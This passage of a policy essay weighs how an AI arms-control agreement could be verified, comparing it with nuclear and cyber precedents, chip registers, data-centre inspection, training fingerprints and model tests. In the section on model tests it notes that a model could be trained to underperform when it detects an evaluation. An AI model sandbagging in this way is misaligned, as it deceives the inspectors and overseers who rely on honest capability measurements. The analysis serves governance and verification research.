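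*Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause*, published in The National Interest, draws a more hopeful argument from nuclear history. It recounts that policing the secret nuclear work of two enormous countries once looked daunting too. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet test in 1949, but sensors led to agreements only after people had worked out how to design limits around what the sensors could detect. Designing limits around what can be detected is good advice for any negotiator, but it helps less with exploits because they emit nothing that a distant sensor could pick up.

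### Wassenaar without inspectors

The Wassenaar Arrangement avoids most of these problems because it covers exports, which each member supervises for itself, and doesn't try to verify possession. According to its *About Us* page, members report every six months on their arms transfers to outside countries and on certain dual-use sales that they approved or refused. The group has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. The WTO describes the group's decisions as politically binding, which means that members have made a promise to each other but have not signed a treaty.

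This was enough to produce common lists, but it gives members few ways to respond when one of them applies the lists loosely, as Italy did with Hacking Team. If a member left its spyware sales out of its reports, the others would have to learn of them from spies or journalists.

Since 2022 Russia's vetoes have weakened even the lists, though SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that small updates continue. The Wassenaar Arrangement reports that in December 2025 its members clarified entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

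France, Germany, Italy and four other EU states adopted national lists for emerging technologies to get around the veto. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that these lists can differ in wording and coverage. To restore a common text, the EU updated its own list in 2025 to include items that Russia had blocked. Another update in September 2026 added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

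The United States and its allies have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that excludes Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Such a group could add an entry for AI models much faster, but its members would still have no way to check on each other, and Russia would no longer be even nominally committed. China's absence matters more for AI because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. A supplier group without China could delay the spread of American models but not Chinese ones.

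### Rules about conduct

States can agree on how to behave even when they can't verify what others have. In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts, including experts from the United States, Russia and China, proposed eleven voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace. Under these norms, for instance, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. States should also seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and techniques, but that norm doesn't define a malicious tool or include a way to check compliance.

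The American and Chinese presidents endorsed the experts' report that year. China-US Focus sees this as a sign that states can agree on rules of conduct even where formal treaties look unpromising. The two governments also discussed a ban on attacking each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, which the Wilson Center described as potentially the first cyber arms control agreement.

In the year after the two presidents met, security firms and officials reported less Chinese hacking for commercial secrets, which the presidents had addressed in a separate declaration. China-US Focus cautions that the decline may have begun before the meeting. With rules about conduct, investigators can sometimes tell that attacks have become rarer, but they seldom know whether a promise caused the decline or the attackers became better at hiding.

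Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to address the market for commercial spyware and other hacking tools. In April 2025 more than twenty states supported its Code of Practice for States. The code sets out voluntary guidelines for controlling exports, putting state agencies' own use of such tools under legal oversight and avoiding suppliers that behave irresponsibly. It has no inspectors. Israel, home to NSO Group, was not among the initial supporters.

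The code's most promising feature is that it addresses governments as customers. A state that refuses to buy from a company with a record of abuse doesn't need to verify anything abroad. If enough wealthy governments did the same, the company would have a commercial reason to drop its worst clients. But spyware purchases are usually secret, so the public can't easily see whether a supporter of the code is keeping to it. A country that published its list of approved suppliers would make its compliance much easier to check.

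### Which parts of an AI model can outsiders see?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from the outside, and that inspectors who examined the algorithms closely enough to tell the two apart would learn about many other weapons and products. They think governments would do better to agree on behavior than on capabilities.

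This is persuasive for an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. But states could instead limit every model above a certain size or ability, whatever its purpose, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on mechanized armies easier to check. Such a ban would have harmed the civilian economy. A limit on the largest AI models would be less drastic because people could still use smaller ones, though its economic cost would grow as the best models became more valuable.

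Vaynman and Volpe also excluded the means of production and components such as microprocessors from their data. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on counting such a component, so the data on past treaties don't directly test these proposals.

A large training run is hard to hide. Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, and each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the state needs roughly 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines.

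Efficient training makes verification much harder. On the same assumptions, training Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations would take about 1,900 chips and under three megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary data center. Within a few years, an agreement that relied on spotting large buildings would therefore also need a way to find smaller ones.

A trained model's weights are almost as easy to hide as an exploit. DeepSeek-R1's weights fit on a portable drive, and one server with eight large-memory chips can run the model. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once to search for software flaws, takes far more equipment. So an agreement might be able to limit how intensively a state uses a forbidden model even if the other parties couldn't establish whether the state had one.

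### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so states could register each chip when it leaves the factory and track it from owner to owner. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare serial numbers with the register. A missing chip would be a warning, though inspectors wouldn't know what it was being used for. The register would also omit chips sold before it began and any that a state produced secretly.

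A chip can also help establish its own location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, confirmed that it had built optional software that uses this kind of delay to estimate where chips are. The software was designed for customers who want to track their equipment, and a state determined to cheat would cooperate less.

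Outsiders already do some inspection of data centers from a distance. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power of large AI data centers. Visiting inspectors could count the chips and examine the cables between them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer customers' questions by itself. An agreement could therefore limit the connections between these small groups, so that a data center could serve customers but not easily train a very large model.

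The distinction between training a model and serving customers is becoming less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which closely resembles serving customers and needs less communication between chips. A state could declare that a data center is for ordinary use, then improve a model there by having it practice programming or hacking tasks.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips had been doing without watching them constantly. Each chip would periodically record a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full record of its training. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer which training run each fingerprint came from, and repeat a small part of that run to see whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprint.

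Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of visiting every one. If a state secretly uses 2% of its registered chips for a forbidden run and inspectors check 150 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one of those chips is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. That chance is about the same whether the state has ten thousand chips or a million. The calculation assumes that the state can't tamper with the records and that the chips used for the forbidden run are on the register.

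Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud tested part of the idea the same year. They showed that a verifier could catch many attempts to lie about a model's training data, partly because a model tends to memorize text it was recently trained on. But they worked with small language models of the GPT-2 generation, and nobody has publicly used such a method to verify a leading model for a rival government.

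The tamper-proof records are a weak point too. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers whose processors were supposed to protect them. The researchers needed physical access to the machines, and a state has that access in its own data centers. Seals, cameras and surprise visits could make tampering riskier, as they do at nuclear plants, but they also bring inspectors closer to what the state wants to keep secret.

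**Tests of declared models.** Inspectors could directly measure a model's ability to find flaws or write exploits. This is the most developed of the four methods, as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed. A foreign government can test a public model without the developer's permission.

A test applies only to the model that the developer presents. The developer could submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly when it detects a test. A cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights would help inspectors detect a substitution, because finding a different fingerprint on the servers later would show that the weights had changed. The fingerprint would not show whether the tested model was capable of more than its results indicated.

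| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | What people have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Missing or relocated chips | Unregistered chips, and what registered chips do | Optional location software |
| Data center inspection | Large undeclared sites, forbidden connections between chips | Small sites, reinforcement learning disguised as ordinary use | Tracking from satellite images and permits |
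| Training checks | False descriptions of declared runs | Runs on unregistered chips, tampered records | Experiments with small models |
| Model tests | Dangerous abilities in a declared model | Hidden models, deliberate failure | Joint government testing of Kimi K3 |

The four methods cover some of each other's gaps. For example, a model test is much more useful if chip records make it unlikely that the developer has a second, secret model. But all four depend on finding most of the chips. A state with 2,000 unregistered chips could comply with every inspection and still train a model like Kimi K2.5.

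They also bring back the problem of inspections that reveal too much, because repeating part of a training run requires the weights and the training data. The sensor proposed for the missile plant suggests a solution. A computer that both sides have examined could repeat the calculation in a sealed room and report only whether the results matched. Building a computer that two rival intelligence services would trust may be harder than working out the mathematics. Private agreements face a similar problem, since the perplexity limit that OpenAI proposed would require companies to let someone check a number they now measure on their own secret code.

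### Comparing models with cyber weapons

AI models are in some respects better candidates for an agreement than exploits. Building a leading model takes a large site and equipment from a few suppliers. Borghard and Lonergan's objection that nobody can count cyber weapons is much weaker for AI, because inspectors can count chips and test a model's abilities. Testing also does less damage, since a model works just as well after an inspector has tested it, while an exploit may become worthless once an inspector has seen it.

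Letting a rival inspect a model's weights is more dangerous than showing it an exploit, which risks the loss of only one weapon. An inspector who copied the weights would have the whole model, including whatever it can do in medicine, engineering and war. States are therefore likely to refuse access to the weights and insist on tests that return only answers or scores.

Hidden weights also stay useful for longer than hidden exploits. If a state stopped making exploits, its existing ones would gradually stop working as software companies fixed the flaws they relied on, but a stored model can keep finding new flaws. A state could train a forbidden model before an agreement took effect, hide the weights and then open all its data centers to inspectors.
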